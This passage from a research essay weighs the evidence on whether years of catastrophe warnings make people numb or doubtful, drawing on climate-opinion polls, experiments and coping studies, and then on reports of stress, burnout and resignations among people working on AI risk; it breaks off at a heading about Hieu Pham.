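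The recession fits the timing better, but data on individuals give it less support. A survey of the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little evidence that people stopped believing in climate change because their own finances or local economy had got worse. This counts against the idea that people who lose income drop a belief that is expensive to act on. It is weaker evidence against a change in the national mood, because comparing hard-hit people with luckier ones can't detect an effect that reached everyone equally.

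In that panel, loss of belief was associated with changing political cues, the statements and votes from which citizens learn what politicians on their own side think. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) had reached a similar result by combining 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. It compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning and political cues, while also accounting for the economy. Political cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it depended largely on what politicians said and how the economy was doing.

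A summary of the study by The Journalist's Resource quotes its finding that the most important cues came from Congress. Public concern rose with statements by Democrats and fell with Republican votes against environmental measures. Concern also rose with media coverage, although the effect faded quickly. If the public had been reacting against the warnings, one would expect heavy coverage to reduce concern.

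The timing also favours a political explanation. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle and Jenkins describe how concern grew through 2006 and early 2007, with a strong but brief boost from Gore's film, then declined after Republicans began to question the seriousness of the problem in 2007. Concern rose again in 2009 when Democrats in the House of Representatives promoted a climate bill, and fell sharply when Republicans and other conservatives campaigned against the Senate's version. If the public had tired of climate change, its concern should not have recovered during another noisy argument about it.

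Gallup's polling on worry shows the same rise and fall. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010. Worry in 2010 was far below its 2007 level but slightly above its 2004 level. If years of warnings had worn the public out, it might well have fallen below the 2004 level.

The Brulle study covers only nine years, or 36 quarters, and the recession, the change of president and the fight over the climate bill all came within about two years, so their effects are difficult to separate. Politicians also respond to voters, so falling concern may have caused some of the Republican votes. The researchers did not measure fatigue. They showed that other factors could account for much of the change in concern, which leaves less for fatigue to explain but doesn't rule it out.

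Carmichael and Brulle's follow-up, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, covered 2001 to 2013 and again found that political cues and the economy influenced concern. It also found an effect of weather, which the earlier study had not. The result on weather evidently depends on the years and methods used, so we should not rely too heavily on the exact ranking of the causes. In both studies, publicising scientific information made little or no difference.

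Political cues and distrust of alarming messages can also work together. When a senator says that climate campaigners are exaggerating, he gives his supporters a cue and a reason to resent the next warning. Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought Gore's prominence had made the issue more partisan, and wrote that the loudest campaigners drove away a moderate or conservative for every liberal they recruited. But this is polarisation rather than fatigue. Fatigue should have reduced belief in climate change among supporters of both parties, particularly those who had listened to the most warnings, whereas political cues should have reduced it mainly among supporters of the politicians who changed their message.

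### Did other worries crowd out climate change?

The psychologist Elke Weber has suggested that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so worrying more about one danger leads them to worry less about others. This could look much like fatigue in a poll. A woman who loses her job in 2009 may stop worrying about the climate while she looks for another, without being tired of the subject or doubting the science. Her worry about the climate should return once she is working again.

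This idea is consistent with the finding that recession reduced concern, and with another result in Brulle and Jenkins's summary, that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan contributed to the decline. But the index measured concern about the threat, so it doesn't show whether people felt less worried, thought the danger was smaller, or both.

Polls that ask people to rank problems are even less informative. After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, an Ipsos/Reuters poll found that Americans ranked terrorism, health care, the economy and immigration above the environment and energy. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019), an article on a long-running series of surveys, cites this as evidence that people gave the issue low importance. But a person who becomes more afraid of terrorism will rank climate change lower even if she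 is as worried about it as before. The same flaw affected the polls in which Vietnam displaced nuclear war as the nation's most important problem.

The ideas of a finite pool of worry and apocalypse fatigue also suggest different advice for campaigners. If an unrelated crisis has displaced worry about climate change, campaigners may only need to wait for the crisis to pass, and softening a message that had worked would be a mistake. If their own warnings have made people distrustful, waiting is less likely to help.

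### Experiments on dire messages

Experiments can show what a frightening message does to a person, which polls can't. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg, 2011) reported two experiments that Feinberg ran with Robb Willer at Berkeley. They thought that dire messages threaten a common belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People who hold this belief could protect it by denying or discounting global warming, and would then be less willing to do anything about it.

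Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second study of 45 online participants in 15 American cities. Half of them unscrambled sentences saying that justice always prevails, and the others unscrambled sentences saying that it often doesn't. The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before they answered questions about climate change, such as how solid they thought the evidence was.

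According to *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), the original work found that dire messages made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical when the problem seemed unsolvable, but less sceptical when the messages also offered solutions. People with a weak belief in a just world showed neither effect. Even on the original results, then, frightening content alone did not cause the harm, and campaigners could have avoided it by including solutions. This resembles the prediction that fear backfires when people see nothing effective to do.

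The more serious problem is that the study had only 45 participants, about 22 in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and messages rarely have effects that large. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups as small as the drop in condemnation in the repeated-headline experiment. A study with 45 will usually miss such an effect, and if it does find one, it will probably exaggerate its size.

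In 2021, Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect reliably. They also thought public opinion might have changed in the ten years since, and proposed replications with a total of 6,860 participants.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated tests of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of them were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on the attitudes and behaviour of 13,544 Americans, and six had significant effects. So a single message can change what people say about climate change, but we can't tell which messages do so from how often researchers cite them.

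Evidence that fear helps has been fragile too. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and become more willing to take part in activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample, and found neither effect. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes selective analysis a less likely explanation for the failure. The 2018 result is therefore no stronger a basis for using fear in campaigns than Feinberg's is for opposing it.

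Nordhaus and Shellenberger were too confident when they wrote in *Lukewarm response to global warming*, a later opinion piece, that more than a decade of research suggested fear-based appeals about climate change "inspire denial, fatalism and polarisation". They also grouped together reactions that should have different effects on how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who throws away a campaign leaflet may be in denial and think a catastrophe is unlikely, or may be a fatalist who thinks it is coming and nobody can prevent it. The fatalist may think it more likely than the campaigner does.

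Like most research on fear appeals, these experiments measure people's responses soon after they receive a message, so they can't show whether people grow weary after years of warnings. Researchers could test this by sending one group frightening climate news every week for several years and another group equally accurate but calmer news, and asking both about their estimates, their worry and how much they had read. The repeated-headline experiment came closest to this design, and it found a slight rise in belief, the opposite of what Nordhaus and Shellenberger would predict. But it lasted only 15 days, and nobody asked the readers to change how they lived.

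### High estimates, low priority

George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2017) asked 1,266 American adults to rate, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how likely they thought it was that global warming would cause humans to become extinct.

| Estimated chance of human extinction from global warming | Share of Americans, May 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 26% |
| 10–29% | 23% |
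| 30–49% | 10% |
| 50–59% | 14% |
| 60% or more | 25% |
| No answer | 3% |

The average answer was about 38%, if we take the middle of each ten-point band the survey used. We shouldn't take this figure too literally. The question set no time limit, so a respondent might have been thinking of the next century or the next hundred thousand years. More than twice as many people also chose the band from 50% to 59% as chose the bands on either side of it, probably because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Even without that band, a quarter of Americans thought extinction more likely than not.

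People who gave these answers had not concluded that the warnings were hype. Yet only weeks later, the Ipsos/Reuters poll put the environment behind terrorism and health care. Americans in the early 1980s similarly gave nuclear war high odds but did little about it. One survey in 2017 can't show whether people had given climate change more attention before, so fatigue may never have played a part in the combination of a high estimate and a low priority.

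Between 2006 and 2010, a period for which we have repeated polls, belief in climate change and worry about it both fell. Lifton's theory suggests a different pattern. The decline fits the original claim of apocalypse fatigue, but it fits the influence of political cues equally well, since a voter who hears from a trusted politician that the danger is exaggerated has reason to both doubt it and worry less.

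The phrase has since taken on a meaning closer to Lifton's. The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes used it in the title of a 2017 TED talk on turning apocalypse fatigue into action. The talk and his 2015 book describe five psychological defences against climate news, which he calls the "five Ds". The notes to The Climate Book's *Overcoming Climate Apathy* cite these defences alongside a 2021 survey of the G20 countries in which about three quarters of people were deeply concerned. In this usage, the problem is getting people who already believe the warnings to act. The notes recommend three opportunities or actions for every threat in a message, to give the energy tied up in fear and worry a healthy outlet.

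Nordhaus's complaint has changed too. In *Did Exxon Make It Rain Today?* (2024), he still argues that climate campaigners have polarised the public, but he also blames catastrophic news coverage for leaving many people "gripped by a terror about the future". He thinks news organisations now compete for narrow audiences, and that outlets such as the *New York Times* publish a continual stream of stories about climate disasters because their readers want them. If he is right, the people most exposed to these warnings are frightened and convinced, and they keep reading.

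## How do people cope with years of climate fear, and do their beliefs change?

Long exposure to climate warnings does not usually seem to calm people. When researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, average worry stayed about level for months, and in the longest study it rose over eight years. It is harder to say whether beliefs about the danger change, because researchers have mostly tracked feelings and behaviour, and because some common ways of coping consist partly of believing that things will turn out well.

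### Three ways of coping among young Swedes

The psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds in late 2009 for *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012). She asked them how well each statement on a list described what they did or thought when something reminded them of climate change. The statements fell into three groups, and a child could agree with some from each.

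One group was about acting on the problem, such as looking up what a child can do or talking with family and friends about how to help. Ojala calls this *problem-focused coping*, Lazarus and Folkman's term. The second, which she calls *meaning-focused coping*, was about finding reasons for hope. Children who scored high on it agreed that more and more people were taking climate change seriously, or trusted scientists to come up with a solution. The third, which she calls *de-emphasising the threat*, included "I think that the problem is exaggerated", "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime" and the idea that climate change is a good thing because summers will get warmer.

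In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) gave about 320 older pupils nearly the same list. The table shows how strongly each way of coping correlated with their other answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Way of coping | Worry about climate change | Optimism about climate change | Environmental behaviour | Life satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
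| Acting on the problem | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Finding meaning or trust | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| De-emphasising the threat | −0.47 | 0.15 | −0.49 | 0.02 |

The pupils who worried most also tended to do the most. But the figure of 0.68 is partly an artefact of overlap between the coping and environmental behaviour scales. Talking with friends about how to help counts as coping, and trying to influence one's parents counts as environmental behaviour.

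In both age groups, pupils who did more to act on the problem had felt slightly more anxious or low in general, with correlations of 0.19 among the twelve-year-olds and 0.18 among the older pupils. Among the twelve-year-olds, the link disappeared once Ojala allowed for worry about climate change. Ojala considers two explanations, which a single questionnaire can't separate. Looking for things to do may remind a child how little she can do. Or a child who is anxious about most things may also worry about the climate, and look for something to do because of that worry.

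Hope seemed to protect the active children. Twelve-year-olds who acted more on the problem felt clearly worse if they used little meaning-focused coping, but acting made no significant difference to mood among those who used a lot of it. Ojala suggests that teachers who encourage action should also encourage trust and optimism, though not naively. This advice is sensible if trust improves mood, but she also points out that a sunny temperament may produce both the trust and the better mood in some children.

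### When a way of coping is also a belief

A boy who agrees that the problem is exaggerated may be calming himself, or he may simply believe it, perhaps because his father says so. Either way, his answer is scored as coping on Ojala's scale. The same is true if he agrees that nothing serious will happen in his lifetime, which is close to a plain prediction. So when pupils who de-emphasise the threat worry less, we can't tell whether they have calmed their fear or were never afraid.

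Ojala argues that these answers reflect emotion as well as opinion, because the twelve-year-olds who gave them also felt less anxious and depressed in general. But the correlation was only −0.16, which would explain less than 3% of the differences in mood, and among the older pupils it was −0.09 and not statistically significant. A child who thinks the danger is exaggerated also has one less thing to be sad about, whether or not he adopted the belief for comfort.

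Many children who played down the threat of climate change around 2009 probably had little fear to cope with. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, a study from the Galápagos, cites a Swedish survey from that year in which 70% of the children and 38% of the adolescents said they worried little or not at all about climate change.

Pupils who de-emphasised the threat also tended to care less about the environment (a correlation of −0.49). Once Ojala allowed for values, perceived knowledge, gender and conversations with parents and friends, de-emphasising the threat only modestly predicted doing less for the environment and no longer predicted a lower sense of efficacy.

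Meaning-focused coping involves beliefs too. Someone who trusts scientists to find a solution should give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone who doesn't. One university student, quoted in a talk by Ojala (2025) in *Psychology and Climate*, tries to "convince myself that if everybody does something, it will help". The student is trying to feel better by strengthening a belief rather than by doubting the science.

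If hopeful pupils do give lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe, a falling estimate need not mean disengagement. In the table, both the pupils who found meaning or trust and those who de-emphasised the threat were more optimistic than average, but the first group tended to do more for the environment and the second tended to do less. A survey that recorded only how likely pupils thought a catastrophe was might therefore not distinguish the two groups.

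Pessimism can be just as misleading. *Distress and denial*, a study of Dutch people aged 16 to 35, sorted them into six profiles. The most distressed reported more hope and active coping, while fatalism and limited engagement went with denial. The link between fatalism and denial is surprising, since fatalists and deniers should disagree about the danger. Perhaps people who feel helpless console themselves by doubting the danger, as theories of fear control predict. But those profiles also had little trust in institutions, and someone who distrusts both scientists and governments could easily doubt the science and feel fatalistic about politics.

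### Distress in ten countries

For *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life, and 56% said climate change made them think humanity is doomed.

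These people had heard about climate change for most of their lives, and those with more gloomy thoughts tended to worry more, with a correlation of 0.48. If numbing were the usual response, many of them would be convinced of the danger but feel little, as in the middle rows of the table of estimates, worry and engagement. So numbing is unlikely to be usual among young people who have grown up with climate warnings.

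There could still be a numb minority. About 16% were worried only a little or not at all, and 29% said climate change made them feel indifferent. But the answers about indifference are hard to interpret. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them feel afraid and 48% said it made them feel indifferent, so at least 38% must have said both. Lifton described numbness and anxiety as alternating, and some of these people may have been reporting that. Another explanation is that some people tend to say yes to survey questions. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate this tendency, though they also offered "prefer not to say" as an answer.

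The survey also didn't ask people to estimate the probability that humanity is doomed. According to the published list of poll questions, it asked, "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and offered "Humanity is doomed" as one of seven thoughts. The 56% who said yes might include both people who expect extinction this century and people who merely had the thought while watching the news, so we can't convert that figure into a probability.

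The question about daily life was also broad. Trouble with any one of eating, concentrating, work, school, sleeping, time in nature, playing, having fun or relationships counted as a yes. Studies using stricter measures find much less impairment. In research described below, German adults averaged 1.7 on a 13-item scale of climate anxiety that runs from 1 to 7. In Spain, *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* did not find high eco-anxiety scores even among environmental activists, who were more aware of how serious the situation was and more willing to act. The studies differ in ages, countries and questions, but people seem able to worry a great deal about the climate and still get their work done.

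The sample also has limits. Participants came mainly from a commercial online panel whose members collect points for completing surveys. They didn't know the topic before they opened the survey, which reduces the risk that only worried people took part. But only 10,000 of the 15,543 people who began the survey finished it, about 64% (the published figure is 68%), and people bored by the subject may have been more likely to quit. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the research but had no role in the analysis.

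The main limitation for our purposes is that the survey was done only once, so it can't show how people's worry changed over time. Someone who was very worried at 20 may have been even more worried at 16.

### The same people over months and years

The longest follow-up is *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents* (Sciberras and Fernando, 2022), which used data on 2,244 young people who rated their worry four times between ages 10–11 and 18–19. Most were worried, and worry was associated with greater engagement in society, though it could also be associated with depression. *The relationship between climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behavior in adolescents* cites the same research as showing that concern rose over the eight years.

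Simple habituation predicts the opposite. This result doesn't rule habituation out, though, because the children were also growing up. An 18-year-old understands more about climate change than a 10-year-old, and by 2018 there was more alarming news to understand. Each report might have upset them less even as their total distress kept rising.

Shorter studies have mostly found little change. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, average distress was 18.77 at the start and 18.19 a year later, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. Among these young people, 91% were worried about the effects of climate change, but 72% did not believe their actions were making a difference. If feeling powerless quickly led people to shut out their fear, distress would probably have fallen more clearly within a year.

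*Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* (Kühner and Zacher, 2026) followed 1,152 German adults in four rounds over nine months. Worry was very slightly higher in September 2023 than in the following March and June. Lasting differences between people accounted for 87% of the variation in worry, and changes within individuals over time accounted for the other 13%.

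The same study provides a rare check on whether the most worried people drop out. Only 663 people gave complete answers in all four rounds, but the most worried were no more likely to leave. People who missed a round had started with an average worry of 3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for those who stayed. This is only weak evidence about drop-out among campaigners, because leaving an online panel is much easier than leaving a career or a group of friends.

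Kühner and Zacher also tested what people knew about climate change. Those who knew more worried more, but they scored lower on the kind of anxiety that interferes with concentration and work. This counts against the idea that learning about the danger makes people either numb or unable to function. But people can know the main cause of warming without thinking a catastrophe is likely. Also, when a person's knowledge changed between rounds, their anxiety did not reliably change with it.

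#### Does fear at one date predict action at the next?

Climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour probably don't affect each other much, at least among adults over a few months. *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?*, a doctoral thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, surveyed 700 Australians and New Zealanders once a month for five months. After setting aside lasting differences between people, it found no sign that being more anxious than usual one month led people to do more for the environment the next, or that doing more than usual made them less anxious afterwards.

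In Britain, by contrast, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people who were more concerned or anxious were more likely to change their own habits and to take part in activism. Both results can be true, because people who care more about the environment may always worry more and do more than others, without doing anything extra in the months when they are especially frightened. If so, a month of numbness shouldn't reduce their activity much either. But hardly anyone in the Massey sample was very anxious, so the thesis can't show what severe anxiety does.

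There is some evidence that environmental action makes adolescents feel worse. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* describes a doctoral thesis that followed young people for up to three years. The thesis concluded that environmental behaviour alone can increase their distress, since no individual can solve climate change, and recommended strengthening their hope and trust in what communities can do. This fits Ojala's finding about children who act without much hope. Adults may differ because they have more control over how they live, or perhaps because the effect takes more than a few months to show.

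*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) uses data from a large British study that has followed people since before they were born. At about 30, 41% were very concerned about the impact of climate change and another 48% were somewhat concerned. After adjusting for earlier mental health and other differences, the researchers found little evidence that concern affected depression, anxiety or well-being one to two years later. It also mattered little whether people thought their own actions would make a difference. Only about 8% of the sample had complete data, so the result depends heavily on how the analysis handled the missing data.

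In *Climate anxiety and its association with health behaviours and generalized anxiety*, people answered questions 20 times at two-week intervals. Their climate anxiety did not rise and fall with their general anxiety. They drank more alcohol when they were more anxious about the climate than usual, but none of the other health behaviours studied changed with climate anxiety. The drinking could be emotion-focused coping, but the researchers examined many behaviours, so the link may be due to chance.

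Most of these results concern feelings and behaviour, so they don't show whether a teenager who plays down the threat at 14 will think it less likely at 17. A Finnish project comes closer because it measured both distress and denial. The University of Helsinki's *Four groups of adolescents experiencing climate distress identified in longitudinal study*, which covered more than 3,000 people aged 11 to 15, reports that adolescents can feel strong distress about climate change while denying that it exists. The table of estimates, worry and engagement doesn't include that combination. These adolescents might still be trying to argue themselves out of a fear, or they might be upset by the arguments about climate change rather than by the climate.

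### How climate scientists keep working

Climate scientists are exposed to more bad news about the climate than almost anyone else. In *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, Head and Harada (2017) studied how a sample of them in Australia managed their emotions. These scientists emphasised dispassion, suppressed painful feelings, made jokes and switched off from work. Head and Harada concluded that suppressing painful feelings helped the scientists persevere.

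Their situation resembles the second row of the table, in which people feel less but stay engaged, and the selective numbing that Lifton thought he had needed in Hiroshima. If Head and Harada are right, emotional distance is a poor sign that someone is about to leave the field, and may be part of the reason they stay.

However, people can suppress a feeling and still have it. The scientists had practical reasons to appear calm. Scientific norms favour detachment, and climate deniers, who had a strong influence in Australia, could have used a public show of distress to attack them. A scientist might therefore seem numb to a journalist but be frightened at home, although these scientists also managed their emotions to protect themselves and their families.

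Some of their colleagues elsewhere reject the rule that scientists should hide their feelings. In Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’*, climate scientists respond to attacks on their objectivity. Lisa Schipper of the University of Bonn says that no science is entirely unbiased, and that researchers have to take steps to stop their bias from taking over. Another scientist, Maharaj, asks where people would find the impetus to do better work if they didn't acknowledge their emotions. Head and Harada also thought that scientists needed to acknowledge and discuss painful feelings. That may well be good for the scientists, but Head and Harada's own finding suggests that suppression was useful, and anything that replaced it would have to serve the same purpose.

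Suppression might affect what scientists believe, but their work limits the effect. A scientist's estimate of future warming rests on measurements and models that other people check, so she can't easily lower it just because she is tired of being afraid. She has much more freedom in judging whether governments will act in time or societies will collapse, because no model settles those questions. If years of exposure do bias her, the bias is more likely to appear in those judgements.

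Like nuclear strategists, the scientists still at work may be an unusual group. Suppression could look like a successful way of coping only because those for whom it failed have changed fields.

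## What is reported among people who work for years on AI risk?

People who work on AI risk seem to become strained and tired more often than numb. The evidence is thin, consisting of one small survey, the impressions of a few therapists, press interviews with unnamed staff and the public statements of people who resigned. None of it compares a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe early in their career with their estimate years later, so we can learn more from it about worry and engagement than about belief.

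### A survey of people in high-stakes causes

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, described the survey on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to build careers around problems such as AI safety. His team had questioned people who work on AI, other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) or animal welfare. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

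| Difficulty connected with the work | Share reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Trouble switching off | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing they aren't good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent picked six difficulties from the list. About half (52%) said these difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back on the work or leaving it because of them. Yet very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression. Greenberg interprets this to mean that the work is hard on people but doesn't usually make them ill. That is plausible, but the survey may have missed people whom the work had made seriously ill, because they had already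 left the field or didn't feel up to responding.

The percentages are rough. If only 60 people answered the question about leaving, the 45% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Respondents also chose to take part, and people who find their work painful have more reason to answer questions about its psychological toll, while those who had gone numb might not have bothered. Respondents decided for themselves what "burnout" meant, which is a looser standard than the World Health Organization's definition. The figures also combine people who fear a future catastrophe with people who work on factory farming, where the suffering is already happening.

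One survey question may have made the work look more harmful than it is. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, recalled that respondents had to rate how difficult the work had been for their mental health, from not at all to a lot. A couple of them complained that they had no way to answer that it had helped. They said hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the danger had largely resolved it. Others said their anxiety fell once they started doing something, however small. Young people in Sweden and Finland who acted on climate change without much hope tended to feel worse, but a job in AI safety probably gives people more reason to think they are making a difference than recycling does.

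The questions Greenberg described were about people's difficulties and what had helped, so the answers don't show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was.

### People who can't stop checking the news

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. By her account, some of their patients feel a kind of high when they first take up the subject. They believe they have learned something important that few others take seriously, and that they have a chance to help. Some then settle into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They become *hypervigilant* (constantly alert for danger), compulsively check news sites and the social network X, and feel they can't slow down. People who had gone numb or habituated to the danger would presumably check the news less.

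The therapists said burnout becomes more common the longer people do the work. Some patients work as hard as they can until they crash, then start again. One survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and burnt-out procrastination. On a single questionnaire, this person could have appeared highly engaged or barely working, depending on the week.

Other patients grow hopeless as they discover the problem is harder than they had thought, and conclude that nothing they do will matter because everyone is doomed. An outsider who saw such a person working less might assume she had stopped believing in the danger, when she might think it more likely than she did when she began.

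Greenberg used a friend's fear of flying to explain why checking bad news every day fails to calm people. The friend flies regularly but remains terrified. He constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so each safe landing teaches him only that flying is safe if he monitors the weather obsessively and the weather is perfect. On this account, someone who reads every report about AI and comes to no harm learns to keep reading.

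Rodriguez recognized that the analogy is flawed, because flying is safe and AI may not be. She answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer, even if the danger is real. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, people who check the news are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. If he is right, habituation should dull their reactions, so their continued alarm needs an explanation like his. But AI systems have been improving quickly, and a researcher who feels alarmed by a new model may be reacting to something she has just learned.

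We should expect therapists to see more hypervigilance than numbness, because people usually seek therapy when they are distressed, and those who feel numb have little reason to go. The therapists' accounts show that years of thinking about catastrophe can leave people on constant alert, but they are little help in estimating how many others have gone numb.

#### Treating the fear without changing the belief

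A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy asks anxious people to weigh the evidence for their fear. They often find the evidence weak and feel better. If the exercise worked for people who fear an AI catastrophe, they would worry less because they had come to think a catastrophe less likely. Greenberg thinks it is unhelpful for them, since most have already weighed the evidence at length and decided that the danger is real.

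He instead recommends a form of acceptance, like that of a patient who will probably die of an illness but can still improve the odds. The patient stops fighting the thought of death and gets on with the treatment. When Greenberg asked Rodriguez how much fear she would choose to feel if she could set the level, she said much less than she felt then, but not zero.

Someone who followed this advice successfully would worry less but keep the same estimate of the risk and do the same work. A colleague might well think she had become numb. Lifton's surgeons and rescue workers, and the climate scientists who suppressed painful feelings, also felt less while they kept working.

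Greenberg does challenge one belief, saying that anyone who is certain we are doomed is overconfident. This could help a person who has given up, though it would only lower her estimate of the chance of doom from 100% to something less. Rodriguez copes with hopelessness without needing to change her estimate. She thinks about the possible futures in which her work could make a difference and acts as if she were in one of them, while feeling sad about the rest.

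A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published disguised case examples. In one, a computer scientist finds the arguments for the danger from AI solid, but many machine learning experts regard people who worry about it as weird. Under this social pressure, she sometimes thinks the problem might not be so serious after all. She doubts the danger because other people do, and might have doubted it just as much in her first month.

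### Is the danger or the job to blame?

In an online discussion of the survey, one reader pointed out that early-career academics report much the same problems. In one study, 51% of them had considered leaving because of work-related mental-health concerns, and roughly a quarter had symptoms of depression. In Greenberg's survey, 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Many academics also work long hours, compete for status and don't know where their next job will come from. The reader suspected that people in AI safety prefer to blame their distress on the fate of humanity because it is a more flattering explanation.

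The comparison is rough because the academic figures, which the reader found using a chatbot, come from several studies that asked different questions. The 45% in Greenberg's survey, for instance, includes people who had only considered cutting back, while the 51% of academics had considered leaving. But the objection doesn't depend on exact figures. If young historians are about as miserable as young AI safety researchers, we don't need the threat of extinction to explain the researchers' misery.

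Someone replied that academia is a special case, notorious for low pay and for having more people with doctorates than secure jobs. AI safety has more money, so if people there are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and the danger itself is an obvious candidate.

AI safety often doesn't offer the secure jobs that this argument assumes. Many people enter the field through fellowships that last a few months, and then have to apply for a grant, another fellowship or a job. According to figures posted in the same discussion, self-identified AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the fellowships are short or part-time, but temporary work is clearly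 common in the field.

The objection therefore seems at least partly right. Insecure jobs and long hours could explain much of the strain, though similar levels of distress in two fields don't prove that the causes are the same. Researchers could learn more by comparing people in permanent AI safety jobs with people on short fellowships. If fear of catastrophe causes most of the distress, both groups should report similar levels of it.

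The two explanations also overlap. One respondent wrote that because the world's need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". In this case, the size of the danger causes the long hours. Rodriguez admitted that she wants to work harder partly so that people will admire her and her manager will think well of her, a motive that could arise in any job.

### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

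In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, were on sick leave because of stress and receiving counselling. A summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, attributes the low morale and burnout there to having very little time to test models before their release and to worry about how fast AI was improving and spreading. The tight deadlines alone could have caused the burnout, whatever the staff were testing. The report also relied on unnamed sources, and "several" employees could be a small or a large part of a team.

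Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar worries. A DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were resigning or taking sick leave. Some of them felt they were losing control, and some felt they were building something truly harmful. On this account, a lost sense of efficacy and guilt would both contribute to disengagement, and people can feel either without thinking the danger has become smaller.

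A former researcher at the institute said that people who worked on cyber security and on biological and chemical threats were especially shaken by recent progress and kept asking whether anything could stop it. These specialists presumably knew more than most people about what AI might do, yet their familiarity with the subject had not stopped them from being alarmed. But they were reacting to new abilities, such as finding flaws in computer code that people had missed, so this is weak evidence about how they would react to the same warning repeated for years.

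*Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a summary of the same story in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quotes a former employee of the institute who thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. If so, the danger harms people partly through their managers, since a team leader who believes that humanity's survival depends on the next test results may be less willing to let people go home.

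### Three resignations in 2026

According to SBS, the *Financial Times* counted more than twelve senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in two years while expressing concerns about safety. The count leaves out anyone who left quietly after deciding that AI was less dangerous than they had thought. We therefore can't use news coverage to estimate how often people leave because their concern has faded, but we can use it to compare the reasons some people gave.

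#### Mrinank Sharma's change of plan

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023, led its Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry. That reason alone might suggest he had tired of the danger or stopped believing in it.

His resignation letter suggests otherwise. "The world is in peril", he wrote, in a passage quoted in The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*. He blamed a series of connected crises as well as AI and biological weapons. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, so moral discomfort probably contributed to his decision. But most of what he said about his future concerned his new plan to explore a degree in poetry and practise "courageous speech". He gave no probability of catastrophe, and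 nothing in the published passages suggests he thought the danger had fallen.

#### Hieu Pham and the cost to mental health

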